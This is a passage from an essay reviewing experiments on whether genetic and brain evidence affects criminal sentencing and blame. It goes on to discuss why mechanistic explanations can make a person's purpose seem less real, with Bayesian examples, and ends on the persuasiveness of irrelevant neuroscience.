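Experiments with ordinary people who imagine themselves as jurors or judges have often found no mitigating effect. In a study of 960 American adults by Paul Appelbaum and colleagues, claims about genetic predisposition did not sway participants' views of punishment, according to Columbia Psychiatry's *Could Evidence That “It’s in My Genes” Influence Jurors’ Views* (2015). Guillen Gonzalez and colleagues describe another experiment, by Appelbaum and Nicholas Scurich, about an impulsive killing. A genetic explanation of the killer's impulsiveness changed neither the verdict nor the sentence, but evidence that he was abused as a child led to longer sentences.

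*The role of neurological and psychological explanations in legal judgments* (Marshall, Lilienfeld and colleagues, 2017) reports one of the larger tests, with 1,161 people across two studies. The defendant was a psychopath who had strangled another driver after a minor collision. Either a neuroscientist testified about underactive areas in his brain, or a psychiatrist gave a psychological explanation. In the first study, both witnesses stated the error rate of their methods, so that the researchers could test whether people favour brain evidence only because they think it is better science. Some participants also saw a brain scan or a bar graph.

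Neither the type of explanation nor the picture affected how long a sentence people recommended or where they wanted the man to serve it. The first study had 758 participants, which gave it about a 98% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the two explanations. In the second study, Marshall and colleagues removed the statements about error rates, expecting the brain evidence to regain an advantage, but again found no effect on sentences. The first study gave some support to their suspicion that people who regard mind and brain as separate would respond differently to brain evidence, but the second gave none.

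Brain evidence has looked more powerful in some death-penalty cases. The review *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* describes an experiment in which 208 people chose between death and life imprisonment. Testimony about probable frontal brain damage reduced death sentences, but only for defendants at high risk of being dangerous. In another experiment, with 825 people, evidence from brain scans reduced death sentences for defendants with schizophrenia but not for psychopaths. *Unable or Unwilling to Exercise Self-control?* (Blakey and Kremsmayer, 2018) reports that neuroscientific evidence lowered the chance of a death sentence in a capital case that Appelbaum and colleagues devised, while genetic evidence did not. These three results are in the same direction and deserve some weight, but two of them appeared only in one group of defendants, and the group was different each time. Chance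 can produce this kind of pattern when researchers compare many subgroups.

*Does It Matter Whether You or Your Brain Did It?* (Maoz, Sita and colleagues, 2019) tested whether wording alone could produce leniency. All participants read that Jim, the defendant, had hit a man with his car, and that a brain area linked to aggression was unusually active in him. Half then read that Jim's brain "makes him have aggressive feelings" and that he struggles with his brain. The other half read that Jim has aggressive feelings and struggles with himself. The first wording treats the brain as a second agent that acts on the person.

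In the first experiment, with 609 people, average agreement that Jim was guilty was 4.28 out of 7 with the "brain" wording and 4.56 without it (p = 0.036). Recommended jail sentences did not differ. The evidence that the wording affected judgments of guilt was weak even before anyone tried to repeat the experiment. Maoz and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor of 0.47, which means the data were about twice as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had one.

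They then registered their plans in advance and ran two larger experiments. One had 1,794 participants and used a new story about a falling flower pot. The other had 1,810 and repeated their first experiment exactly. Neither found an effect. If the original difference of about 0.15 standard deviations had been real, the exact repetition would have had about a 90% chance of detecting it. These results show that telling people "his brain made him do it" adds little or nothing to the effect of brain evidence. They don't show whether the evidence itself has an effect, because everyone read about the overactive brain area.

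### Less blame but more reason for custody

One reason for null results may be that the evidence can support both lighter and harsher punishment. Legal theorists call such evidence a double-edged sword. If a man's brain makes it hard for him to restrain his anger, he seems less to blame for an attack, but for the same reason he may seem likely to attack someone again. A person who cares about both desert and public safety might therefore leave the sentence unchanged.

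Cheung and Heine looked for the two effects in three studies with about 600 people. Participants read about Patrick, a student who fatally stabbed someone after an altercation. In one version his genes predisposed him to respond to provocation with violence, and in another his upbringing did. In both versions, the cause made violence four times as likely, so the explanations differed only in the type of cause.

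In all three studies, people who read about genes rated Patrick's conscious control lower than people who read about his upbringing did, although in the first study the difference fell just short of significance. They also thought that a defence of diminished capacity, which lowers the seriousness of the crime without excusing it, suited him better (3.64 against 1.96 on a scale from 0 to 6 in the first study). Yet in the first two studies, both groups recommended about the same sentence.

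In the second study, Cheung and Heine used mediation analysis to explain why. The genetic explanation lowered perceived control by 0.67 standard deviations, and each additional standard deviation of perceived control was associated with a recommended sentence 0.22 standard deviations longer. Multiplying these figures gives an estimated reduction in sentence length of roughly 0.14 standard deviations through perceived control. The genetic explanation also made the cause of the stabbing seem more internal to Patrick, and people who saw the cause as more internal recommended longer sentences. The estimated increase through this second path was about 0.08 standard deviations. These estimates are imprecise, and the causation might run the other way, with people who want a long sentence convincing themselves that Patrick was in control.

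The evidence that genetic explanations make offenders seem more dangerous is weaker. In the first study, people who read about genes expected more reoffending than people who read no explanation (4.47 versus 3.32 out of 6), but not significantly more than people who read about upbringing (4.04). The third study also found no difference between genes and upbringing, although a small one appeared when Cheung and Heine combined their data. People may expect more violence from an offender when they are given any lasting cause for it, biological or not.

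In the third study, which had 298 participants, sentences were shorter after a genetic explanation than after an environmental one, averaging 23.96 versus 29.70 on a scale with one-year steps (d = 0.39). The earlier scale had five-year steps, which Cheung and Heine suspect were too coarse to detect the effect. But a coarse scale can't easily explain the null results of Marshall and colleagues, whose participants gave widely varying sentences.

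When participants can choose only a prison term, they have to express every motive through one number. To avoid this, Allen, Vold and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments*, asked 330 people to choose both a prison term and a period of involuntary hospitalisation to follow it, each of up to four years. The defendant had committed a sexual assault. Some participants read that neurologists had found a large tumour in the part of his brain that controls impulses, others that psychologists had diagnosed an impulse control disorder, and others that he was healthy. The tumour or disorder either responded to treatment or did not. The last column of the table gives the sum of the two averages.

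| Defendant | Prison (years) | Hospital (years) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2.49 | 0.46 | 2.95 |
| Disorder, therapy succeeded | 1.39 | 1.27 | 2.66 |
| Tumour, surgeons removed it | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| Disorder, therapy failed | 1.91 | 2.02 | 3.93 |
| Tumour, inoperable | 1.21 | 2.59 | 3.80 |

Averaged across treatable and untreatable cases, the tumour led to shorter prison terms than the psychological disorder (0.95 years against 1.65) and longer hospital stays (1.99 years against 1.65). The effect on prison terms was strong, but the effect on hospital stays was only just significant (p = 0.045). Compared with a healthy man, the man with an inoperable tumour would spend about half as long in prison but, counting hospital time, about ten months longer in custody.

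Fear of the defendant does not explain the longer hospital stays. On average, participants rated the man with a tumour as slightly less dangerous than the man with a psychological disorder, but they rated the two as equally dangerous when treatment failed. Allen and colleagues suggest that people may have felt a duty to provide medical care, whether or not it would cure him, but this is a guess because they did not ask participants about it.

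The tumour reduced blame. Participants rated the man with a tumour as less responsible, less free and less able to stop himself, and these ratings statistically accounted for his shorter prison term. However, the two diagnoses differ in more than wording. A tumour is a growth that invades a person, while an impulse control disorder can sound like another name for his bad temper. Participants also thought the crime reflected the man's character less when he had a tumour. An inherited difference in brain chemistry, for example, might have produced much less leniency.

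How dangerous someone seems after a biological explanation appears to depend on whether the cause looks permanent. Marshall and colleagues' participants found the psychopath slightly less dangerous when a neuroscientist explained his behaviour. In the first study they also found him more treatable, perhaps because doctors could treat a fault in the brain. Blakey surveyed 728 people before or after they watched *Brainstorm*, a play about teenage brain development. In the play, the brain regions that make risks rewarding mature before those that restrain impulses, so teenagers' weak impulse control is real but temporary. People who had seen the play judged a young offender less responsible for a serious assault, and less likely than an adult to reoffend.

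Other studies do show that genetic or brain evidence can count against a defendant. Appelbaum and Scurich's participants feared the killer most when they read about his genes. Allen and colleagues cite an experiment in which brain images increased death sentences when the prosecution presented them. A lawyer can use the same scan to argue that a man couldn't control his actions or that he will never change.

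### Good acts and bad acts

All these experiments rely on participants accepting the causal explanation they read. Lebowitz, Tabb and Appelbaum (2019), in *Asymmetrical genetic attributions for prosocial versus antisocial behaviour*, found that acceptance depends on the behaviour being explained. Participants read about someone who behaved well or badly and rated how large a part genes had played. They consistently gave genes a smaller part in bad behaviour than in good behaviour, even when the text gave a genetic explanation for both.

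Lebowitz and his colleagues suggest that people want to hold wrongdoers responsible and resist explanations that would make this harder. On this view, a genetic cause may reduce blame, but a wish to blame may also lead people to reject the genetic cause. This would help explain why courtroom vignettes have such weak effects, since they mostly describe violent crimes, for which people most want to hold someone responsible.

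The asymmetry could also arise without any wish to punish. People may believe that human beings are good by nature and do harm only when something goes wrong, so they would trace kindness to genes and cruelty to circumstances. A mediation analysis supported the motivational account, but it is again uncertain which judgment came first. Some direct evidence also counts against the motivational account. Blakey and Kremsmayer report that Scurich and Appelbaum gave people genetic explanations for deviant behaviour that wasn't criminal, where one might expect less emotional resistance to an excuse. The explanations still had no effect.

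Resistance to genetic explanations of bad behaviour may not be scientifically justified. Guillen Gonzalez and colleagues cite a review of behavioural genetics that attributes 56% of the variation in antisocial personality and behaviour to genetic influences. That figure describes differences across a population and doesn't explain why a particular person committed a particular act. It does suggest that looking for genetic causes is about as reasonable for antisocial behaviour as for many other traits. A person could fully accept a genetic cause and still, like Morse, blame the offender just as much.

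### Evidence in real courts

Cheung and Heine mention two Italian murder cases in which courts relied partly on behavioural genetics when they reduced the defendants' sentences. One sentence fell by a year, and the other fell from life imprisonment to 20 years.

*An empirical study of the use of neuroscience in sentencing* includes 276 cases from New South Wales, Australia, in which the court heard neuroscientific evidence other than brain images.

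| Role of the evidence in the sentence | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only mitigating | 103 | 37% |
| Both mitigating and aggravating | 15 | 5% |
| Only aggravating | 1 | Under 1% |
| None, or unclear | 157 | 57% |

Cases with brain images had similar outcomes. The evidence had no clear effect in over half of the cases, and when it did have one, it nearly always helped the offender. Blakey cites an analysis of 800 other cases, which also found that neuroscience evidence was mitigating on balance. The American legal scholar Deborah Denno surveyed criminal cases involving behavioural genetics and found none in which the prosecution had introduced it. The German judges' hospital orders rose significantly when the prosecution presented the genetic evidence, so Denno's finding makes that result less worrying in practice.

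Court records can't replace the experiments. Defence lawyers choose when to offer such evidence, presumably when they expect it to help. A judge's stated reasons don't show what the sentence would have been without it. A defendant with documented brain damage may also have other grounds for leniency, such as low intelligence or a history of illness. The Australian figures show how often judges cite the evidence in an offender's favour, but not how much it shortens sentences.

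### Sentence, control and intention

Biological evidence does not reliably shorten prison terms. It reduced sentences by about 8% among American judges, but not at all among the German judges or the participants in Marshall and colleagues' two studies. Cheung and Heine found a reduction in only one of three studies. Allen and colleagues found a large reduction, but their experiment involved a tumour, which few defendants have. A gene variant or a general account of a psychopath's brain would probably have little or no effect, while a specific injury or disease that appears to have changed the person would probably have a larger one.

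Genetic or brain evidence lowers judgments of control and responsibility more often than it lowers sentences, but those judgments don't always fall. Blakey and Kremsmayer told 759 people about a man who attacked his neighbour with a hammer in a rage. Testimony described the man's usual level of self-control, good or bad, and attributed it either to him or to his brain. Participants held the man less responsible for having an impulsive disposition when the testimony attributed it to his brain. But they blamed him just as much for the attack and thought he had just as much choice about it.

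Judgments of intention, which are the closest to attributions of agency, have changed least. In Cheung and Heine's second study, people who read about genes rated Patrick's intent to kill somewhat lower than people who read about his upbringing (2.46 against 3.04 out of 6). Their first study and their third, the largest, found no such difference. In Blakey and Kremsmayer's experiment, the brain testimony made people more inclined to think that the man had acted consciously and "really wanted" to offend. Most of the genetic and brain evidence describes strong impulses or weak restraint, and a person who fails to restrain an impulse to hit someone usually still means to hit him. Evidence would rule out intention only if it described something like Dennett's case of the epileptic kick, in which the cause bypasses what the person perceives and wants.

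## Why would learning the mechanism make a purpose seem less real?

If an epileptic discharge made a man kick someone, people have good reason to doubt that he meant to do it, but they sometimes have similar doubts when the kick is explained by ordinary brain activity. There are at least three possible reasons. People may treat the mechanism as a rival to the man's purpose, so that evidence for one counts against the other. They may still believe he had a purpose but no longer think it is important in explaining the kick. Or reasoning about mechanisms may temporarily suppress the kind of thinking they use to understand minds.

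### Explaining away

When you learn one cause of an effect, other possible causes become less probable, which is called explaining away. A wet lawn suggests it has rained, but less strongly once you learn the sprinkler was on. In 1972 the social psychologist Harold Kelley described a similar pattern in how people explain behaviour, which he called the discounting principle. People give a cause a smaller role in an effect if other plausible causes are present. For example, a critic's praise for a film is weaker evidence that he enjoyed it if the studio paid him.

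Suppose that a man's leg shoots out and hits a bystander. Let G mean that he wanted to kick the bystander, and C that he had an epileptic discharge. Either would be enough to produce the kick, and nothing else would. Before the kick, an observer gives G a probability of 0.5 and C a probability of 0.2, and takes them to be independent. These figures are unrealistically high, but they keep the arithmetic simple:

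P(kick) = 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6

P(G given the kick) = 0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 0.83

P(G given the kick and C) = 0.5.

Seeing the kick raises the probability that the man wanted to kick from 0.5 to 0.83. When the observer learns of the discharge, the probability returns to 0.5, because the discharge would have moved his leg whatever he wanted. It doesn't fall below 0.5, because the discharge is not evidence that he had no wish to kick.

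Now suppose that the wish acts through the mechanism. Let M be a pattern of activity in the brain's motor areas that always produces a kick, and without which no kick occurs. M is present with probability 0.9 if the man wants to kick and 0.1 if he doesn't. The observer again starts by giving G a probability of 0.5:

P(kick) = (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.5

P(G given the kick) = 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9

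P(G given the kick and M) = 0.9.

This time, the observer already knew from the kick that M had occurred, so learning about this mechanism from a brain scan adds no information about what the man wanted.

The two cases follow the same rule. Once the observer knows of a mechanism that guarantees the kick, the kick itself adds nothing, and only the link between the mechanism and the goal matters:

odds of G after learning the mechanism = earlier odds of G × P(mechanism given G) / P(mechanism without G).

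For the discharge, the ratio on the right is 0.2/0.2, or 1, so the odds stay even. For the motor activity, it is 0.9/0.1, or 9, so the odds become 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. Discounting is therefore sound when the mechanism is a rival cause, but not when it is how the goal produces the behaviour.

Learning more about a mechanism can still change the answer. If doctors found a variant of M that is just as common in people who have no wish to kick, the ratio would be 1 and the odds would return to even. The answer depends on whether the mechanism would probably have been there without the goal, not on whether it is physical. For a language model, the question is whether next-token prediction would probably be there even if the model had no goals. A person who believes that neural causes bypass the mind is in effect assuming that the brain's mechanisms would be there without the goal.

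### Do people treat mechanisms as rivals?

People may make mistakes because they stop looking for causes too soon. *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution* proposes a "principle of minimal causation", under which people look for causes until they find a set sufficient for the event, then ignore or dismiss any others. Someone who reasons like this will conclude that the man had no wish to kick, whether they are told of the discharge or the motor activity, when the probability that he did should be 0.5 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. A story in which neural processes "completely cause" every decision, like the one about the Ertans, gives readers a sufficient set of causes in its first few lines.

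Some of the classic evidence for discounting may come from how researchers asked their questions. McClure (1993), in *Discounting Attributions and Multiple Determinants*, points out that many studies reporting strong discounting used measures that restricted people's answers. Some made participants choose one cause. Others used a single scale with one cause at each end, so participants couldn't rate "his brain" higher without rating "his wishes" lower. Neither format let participants say that both causes mattered. To find out whether people discount one cause when they accept another, researchers need to let them rate each cause separately.

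There is some evidence that functional and mechanistic explanations compete. Lombrozo and Gwynne (2014) report in *Explanation and inference* that Heussen (2010) found people discounted functional explanations in favour of mechanistic ones, but only for artefacts. If that result is right, it matters for how people think about machines, which are artefacts.

Lombrozo and Gwynne looked for competition in a different way. They told 252 people about an imaginary plant, animal or artefact. One example was the narp, a plant whose speckled pattern is caused by a gene called XP2 and attracts butterflies that help with pollination. Participants first said why narps have speckles, which they could explain by citing the gene or the butterflies. Then they read about two other speckled plants, one with the same gene but speckles that served as camouflage, and one with a different gene but speckles that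 attracted butterflies. They judged how likely each plant was to have dense speckles if the narp's speckles turned out to be very dense.

People who had explained a feature by its function rated items that shared the function about 0.9 points higher on a nine-point scale. Explaining it by its mechanism did not significantly affect ratings of items that shared the mechanism. The two sets of ratings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05), and in a second experiment, with 484 people, the correlation was positive (0.21). If people treated functions and mechanisms as rivals, the correlation should have been negative, because those who relied heavily on one would have relied less on the other.

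These correlations may mask some competition between the two kinds of explanation, because participants who tend to give high ratings will rate both items highly. Participants were also told that the speckles had both a cause and a function. Lombrozo and Gwynne's experiments therefore show that people can combine the two kinds of explanation when they know both are true, but they don't test whether people who know only the mechanism would infer that there is probably no function.

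The philosopher Kim argued that no event has more than one complete and independent explanation. He thought that ordinary ideas about causation support a similar conclusion about higher-level causes, such as mental states. If the physical parts fully produce an effect, the higher-level cause seems to contribute nothing. Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo (2022), in *Experiments on causal exclusion*, tested whether people without training in philosophy agree. One story concerned yorgis, imaginary plants that damage the arteries of lizards that eat them. Yorgis consist of molecules that bump against the artery walls and crack them. The question was whether a particular yorgi made a lizard ill because it was a yorgi, because it was made of those molecules, or both.

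In an experiment with 322 people, 60% to 91% answered "both", depending on the version of the story and the wording of the question. 2% to 21% said the molecules alone were responsible. Asking what "physically produced" the illness, rather than what caused it, made no significant difference.

A third experiment, with 218 people, found an exception. In one version, yorgis could be made of either of two kinds of molecule, each damaging arteries in its own way. When Blanchard and colleagues asked what had caused the tiny holes in the lizard's arteries, instead of what had caused its illness, 62% to 73% of people who read this version said that only the molecules had caused them. People may therefore accept a higher-level cause for a higher-level effect but not for a microscopic one.

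If they reason similarly about human action, they might agree that a man's wish for revenge and his neurons both caused a punch, but deny that the wish caused his muscle fibres to contract. That would fit Malcolm's remark that a sequence of movements lost "the aspect of action" for him once he thought of it as caused by neural processes. But this is a guess. Blanchard and colleagues deliberately used plants and rocks because many people may not regard mental states as physical, in which case a wish and a neuron might seem more like competing causes than a plant and its molecules do.

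Newspapers sometimes present a brain-based explanation of religious faith as a reason to doubt it, as in a 1998 headline that called a woman's belief in God "just a chemical reaction". In *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations*, Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo tested whether people generally treat such explanations as reasons for doubt. In their first experiment, 173 people read about Michael, who learns from a brain scan that a certain region was active when he expressed a belief, such as that there is a God. Some participants read that activity in this region usually accompanies true beliefs, others that it usually accompanies false ones, and others only that it accompanies beliefs on that subject. All then rated how the discovery should affect Michael's confidence in his belief.

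People thought he should become more confident if the region was linked to true beliefs and less confident if it was linked to false ones. They also thought he should become more confident after the neutral explanation, which gave no information about accuracy. In later experiments, brain-based explanations supported a belief when the mechanism was working normally but not when it was malfunctioning. People's judgments depended on whether the mechanism was doing what it had evolved to do, not on whether it was statistically common.

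This is roughly the distinction that the calculations support. Reasons probably have their usual influence through a mechanism that works properly, while a malfunction could produce the belief whatever the evidence. The distinction may also help explain why a tumour reduced blame more than a gene variant usually does.

The evidence is indirect, however, because participants judged whether Michael's belief was likely to be true, and nobody doubted that he held it. Participants were also more sceptical of a scientific explanation if it attributed their own beliefs to a malfunction, and less sceptical if it attributed opposing beliefs to one.

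The case that people routinely mistake a mechanism for a rival cause is weak. Most people accept two levels of cause for plants and rocks, and not every neural explanation makes them doubt. The mistake is more likely when a description makes the mechanism sound like a fault, or like something that would have produced the behaviour whatever the person wanted.

### Explanatory focus

A purpose can also lose importance without becoming less probable. Björnsson and Persson, in *A Unified Empirical Account of Responsibility Judgments*, illustrate this with a house that burns down after lightning strikes it. The fire also needed oxygen and combustible walls, but people take those for granted and name the lightning. The lightning was itself caused by a separation of electric charge in the air, but mentioning that would only prompt the question of how it led to a fire. A fire engineer who wants to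 know why this house burned when others survived lightning might point to a missing safety feature instead of the lightning, without doubting that lightning struck.

Björnsson and Persson think that people judge responsibility by selecting explanations in this way. On their "Explanation Hypothesis", people hold someone responsible for an event to the extent that they see the person's motives, including a lack of concern, as a significant part of its explanation. The motives must also be of a morally significant kind that tends to produce such outcomes and that praise or blame can influence. An explanation that cites neurons can make the person seem less responsible by moving their motives into the background, like the oxygen in the explanation of the fire.

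They tested the hypothesis by asking people two questions about each of 15 scenarios. In one scenario, Kevin sees a dog in a hot car, decides that it is none of his business and goes shopping, and the dog passes out. Participants rated how responsible Kevin was, and how far they agreed that the dog passed out because he "didn't care enough" about it. Across 463 pairs of answers, the correlation was 0.71. Average ratings were similar when separate groups answered the two questions about four of the scenarios, so people weren't simply trying to be consistent.

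But saying that Kevin didn't care enough about the dog already criticizes him, so some of the correlation may arise because people were expressing the same disapproval twice. A neutral statement, such as "The dog passed out because Kevin decided not to call for help," would be a better test.

A comparison based on earlier work by Knobe avoids some of this difficulty. A company chairman approves a profitable programme, knowing that it will affect the environment and not caring whether it does. In Björnsson and Persson's version, people rated his responsibility at 5.3 out of 6 when the effect was harmful and 1.4 when it was beneficial, although his knowledge and indifference were the same in both cases. Björnsson and Persson suggest that, because people expect others to care about the environment, indifference seems a natural explanation of harm but not of benefit. The chairman's attitude would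 then be significant in the first case and part of the background in the second. People may just be readier to blame than to praise, but Björnsson and Persson asked about responsibility and found almost the same gap that Knobe had found for blame and praise.

The hypothesis can also explain the results of the 2007 experiments by Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran. In one comparison, 89% of people agreed that we should hold people responsible if the complete causes of their decisions are psychological, while only 41% agreed if the causes are neural. People normally explain each other's actions by thoughts and desires, so the psychological version keeps their usual explanation, while the neural version replaces it with one that doesn't mention motives. The gap was considerably smaller when the question concerned a particular person's action, as one would expect if a concrete story makes readers think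 about motives again. In a study by De Brigard and colleagues, it made no difference whether an explanation was neurological or psychological. Björnsson and Persson think this was because both explanations gave readers about the same amount of information about the agent's motives.

The hypothesis may also explain why people hold a murderer or a rapist in a deterministic universe responsible more often than a tax cheat, without assuming that emotion distorts their judgment. A shocking crime makes people ask why this man did it when most people would not. Saying that earlier events caused the crime doesn't answer that question, because earlier events also caused everyone else's good behaviour. His lack of concern for his victim is a better answer because it distinguishes him from other people. A minor offence departs less from what people expect, so they feel less need for such an answer.

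Independent evidence indicates that the question people are asking affects whether they mention a mechanism. In *Explanation by essence*, adults mostly explained the features of artefacts and living things by their purposes. They cited mechanisms such as DNA when asked why members of the same species differ, then returned to purposes when asked why one species differs from another.

A preference for one kind of explanation can also carry over to new cases. In their second experiment, Lombrozo and Gwynne gave people either mechanistic or functional explanations of two items, then asked them to explain two new ones. People who had received mechanistic explanations gave functional explanations for 1.23 of the two new items on average, compared with 1.51 for those who had received functional ones. It made no significant difference whether the new items were of the same type as the old ones, so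 reading about how garments are made could affect how someone explained an animal's stripes. Everyone had again read both the cause and the function of each item, so the people who gave fewer functional explanations had no reason to think a function less likely.

An experiment by Woolfolk, Doris and Darley is a problem for the Explanation Hypothesis. In the experiment's story, terrorists give a man named Bill a drug that makes him obey every order, and then order him to shoot his friend. If the drug controls him completely, what he wants does not help explain the shooting. Yet people held him more responsible when he was happy to do it than when he was unwilling (3.25 against 2.25 on a scale from 1 to 7).

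Björnsson and Persson reply that some participants probably didn't believe the drug left Bill with no control, and that others may have used the responsibility scale to condemn his attitude. Both suggestions are reasonable, but the second is awkward for them because people could have used their ratings of Kevin in the same way.

The hypothesis concerns responsibility, so applying it to attributions of agency requires a further step. If a mechanistic explanation only changes what people find significant, they should still say that the man meant to throw the punch when asked directly. The courtroom experiments are consistent with this, since genetic and brain evidence lowered ratings of control and responsibility more often than ratings of intention. However, people might overlook a goal if nobody asks about it and the description never mentions it.

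A neurologist studying how the brain produces a movement has good reason to shift focus away from the patient's motives. But the neurologist would be wrong to conclude that the motives made no difference, just as the fire engineer would be wrong to deny that the lightning played a part.

### Opposing ways of thinking

Anthony Jack and his collaborators have proposed that the brain makes it hard to think about minds and mechanisms at the same time. Their "opposing domains hypothesis" concerns two brain networks whose activity tends to move in opposite directions. During most demanding tasks, the task-positive network becomes more active and the default mode network becomes less active. Some researchers think the opposition is between attention to the outside world and attention to one's own thoughts. Jack's group thinks it is between reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about other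 people's minds.

In *fMRI reveals reciprocal inhibition between social and physical cognitive domains*, Jack, Dawson and colleagues (2012) tested this by scanning the brains of 45 students as they worked on social and mechanical problems, half presented as text and half as video. In the social problems, someone had a false belief or misunderstood another person's feelings. The mechanical problems were physics demonstrations and puzzles about what would happen next. Students had 20 seconds to read or watch each problem and seven seconds to answer a yes-or-no question. Rest periods let the researchers tell whether activity in a brain area fell below its resting level or only rose less than in another area.

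Social problems reduced activity in the regions associated with mechanical reasoning, and mechanical problems reduced activity in those associated with social reasoning. This happened with both text and video. A difference between inward and outward attention can't easily explain the result, because both kinds of problem required students to attend to a screen, and the social texts were longer than the mechanical ones. The regions closely matched those whose activity is most strongly opposed when people are at rest. Jack and colleagues conclude that physiology limits people's ability to use both ways of thinking at the same time.

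If the researchers are right, someone following an explanation of how neurons fire may be temporarily less able to think about what a person wants. Their university, Case Western Reserve, made a stronger claim when it publicised the study, describing a built-in limit on our ability "to be both empathetic and analytic at the same time". It suggested this might explain how a chief executive could fail to foresee the public reaction to a cost-cutting decision.

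But suppression in a scanner doesn't show that one judgment excludes the other. The students worked on each problem for less than half a minute, and none of them had to explain the same behaviour in both ways. A bilingual person can't speak French and German at the same moment but can accept that a sentence in French and a sentence in German are both true. Similarly, a neurologist might trace the cause of a patient's tremor and a minute later notice that the patient wants to go home. Dennett's account of the three stances requires only that people can switch between them.

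The opposition between the networks isn't absolute either. Boyatzis, Rochford and Jack (2014), in *Antagonistic neural networks underlying differentiated leadership roles*, acknowledge that the two can be active together and cooperate when people reason about others in a highly instrumental way, without real empathy. They say this is more common in people prone to Machiavellian thinking. Working out what a chess opponent wants to achieve, or how a rival company will respond to a price cut, seems to be reasoning of this kind. So even if mechanical thinking suppresses sympathy, it may leave people able to attribute goals. The original experiment can't settle this, because Jack and colleagues deliberately filled its social problems with emotional and moral content.

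Scanning people while they read mechanistic explanations would not easily settle the question. In *Rethinking the role of the rTPJ in attention and social cognition*, Kubit and Jack (2013) warn that a brain area may become more active because it is contributing to a task or only because something has stopped suppressing it. If a region used for social reasoning became more active as a reader finished a passage about neurons, the reader might simply have stopped concentrating. Even if the region were less active during the passage, the reader might still believe that the person described had goals.

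### How to tell the accounts apart

The Erta experiment can't distinguish these accounts, because each can explain its result. The neural version could make chemical causes look like rivals to the Ertans' thoughts, draw attention away from those thoughts, or put readers in a mechanical frame of mind. The statement about mental states that Murray and Nahmias added to their scenarios doesn't distinguish the accounts either, because it denies that the causes are rivals and also draws attention back to the mind.

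The accounts make different predictions about what should reduce an attribution of agency and what should restore it.

| Account | What should reduce the attribution | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining away | Learning of a mechanism that would probably have been there without the goal | Learning that the goal acts through the mechanism |
| Explanatory focus | A question to which the mechanism is the most informative answer | Asking why the person did this and not something else |
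| Opposing domains | An absorbing mechanical task, even one unrelated to the person | A short break or a social task |

To distinguish explaining away from a change of focus, a study could ask participants to rate how likely it is that the person had a certain goal and, separately, how much that goal helps explain what happened. Explaining away should lower the likelihood rating, while a change of focus could lower only the rating of how much the goal explains.

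The story must also leave the goal uncertain, because readers can't explain away a goal that is stated outright. The experiments in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) show why this matters. In one story, a tourist drops a drugged pill from a skyscraper into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone, so he deliberately jumps up and knocks over a table, killing a man named Cedric. In a comparison story, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman kills Cedric because he would rather kill someone than be scalded.

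Across seven experiments, people's judgments of the manipulated person's responsibility fell most when the manipulator bypassed that person's mental states, for example by planting a desire, instead of changing the surroundings to influence the person's choice. "Bypassing" has a slightly different meaning here, because the manipulator bypasses the businessman's usual way of forming desires, but the planted desire still causes the killing.

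Readers knew that the businessman wanted to kill, so they can't have excused him by explaining that desire away. They may have excused him because, as explanatory focus suggests, the tourist's plan seemed a better explanation of Cedric's death than anything about the businessman. But they may instead have explained away a murderous character, since killing because of a drug is much weaker evidence of such a character than killing without it. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to ask about his character as well as his desire.

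The opposing domains hypothesis is the easiest to test by itself. Half the participants could spend a few minutes on physics puzzles and the other half on equally difficult word puzzles. Everyone would then read the same ambiguous story and judge whether the person in it acted on purpose. The physics puzzles contain no information about that person, so they give nobody a reason to discount a goal, and they don't change which explanation of the behaviour is most informative. If the physics group still attributed purpose less often, and the difference disappeared after a short rest, neither explaining away nor explanatory focus would easily account for it, unless a habit of giving mechanistic explanations had carried over from the puzzles. To check for that, researchers could ask participants to explain an unrelated feature, such as an animal's stripes, and see whether the physics group mentioned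 mechanisms more often.

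## Do irrelevant neuroscience details make explanations more convincing?

A mechanistic explanation could also replace one based on purpose simply because it is more satisfying. The principle of minimal causation supposes that people stop looking for causes once they think they have enough. If so, they will stop sooner when an explanation feels complete. Psychologists have tested whether irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations more satisfying, an effect they call the "seductive allure" of neuroscience.

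### A circular explanation with a brain scan

In 2008, Deena Weisberg and four co-authors gave people descriptions of well-established psychological findings, each followed by a good or bad explanation. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who knows less. The bad explanation only repeated the finding: "subjects make more mistakes when they have to judge the knowledge of others" (quoted in Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, 2015, *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*).

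Half of the explanations also mentioned the brain. In the circular explanation, the curse now happened because of "the frontal lobe brain circuitry known to be involved in self-knowledge", and the same repetition followed. Knowing which part of the brain is active doesn't explain why people misjudge what others know, so mentioning it should have made no difference.

People without advanced training found explanations more satisfying when they included irrelevant neuroscience details, especially if the explanations were circular. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) reports that these details swayed students taking a neuroscience course more than introductory psychology students. They did not sway neuroscience experts, who thought they made the good explanations worse.

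Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) repeated the comparison in five online experiments, reported in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised average satisfaction with the circular explanations in all five, and the increase was statistically significant in four. In the largest experiment, with 219 people, average satisfaction rose from 4.18 to 4.58 on a seven-point scale. Pooling their results with those of the original study gave an increase of 0.40 points, with a 95% interval of 0.23 to 0.57.

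### Pictures of brains

People often confuse the first claim with a separate one, that pictures of brains are persuasive. *Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2008) introduced this second claim. In its first experiment, 156 students read short articles about invented brain-imaging studies whose conclusions didn't follow from the data. One article concluded that watching television improves mathematical ability because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. Each article came with a brain image, a bar graph or no picture, and students agreed most strongly that the reasoning made sense when they saw the brain image.

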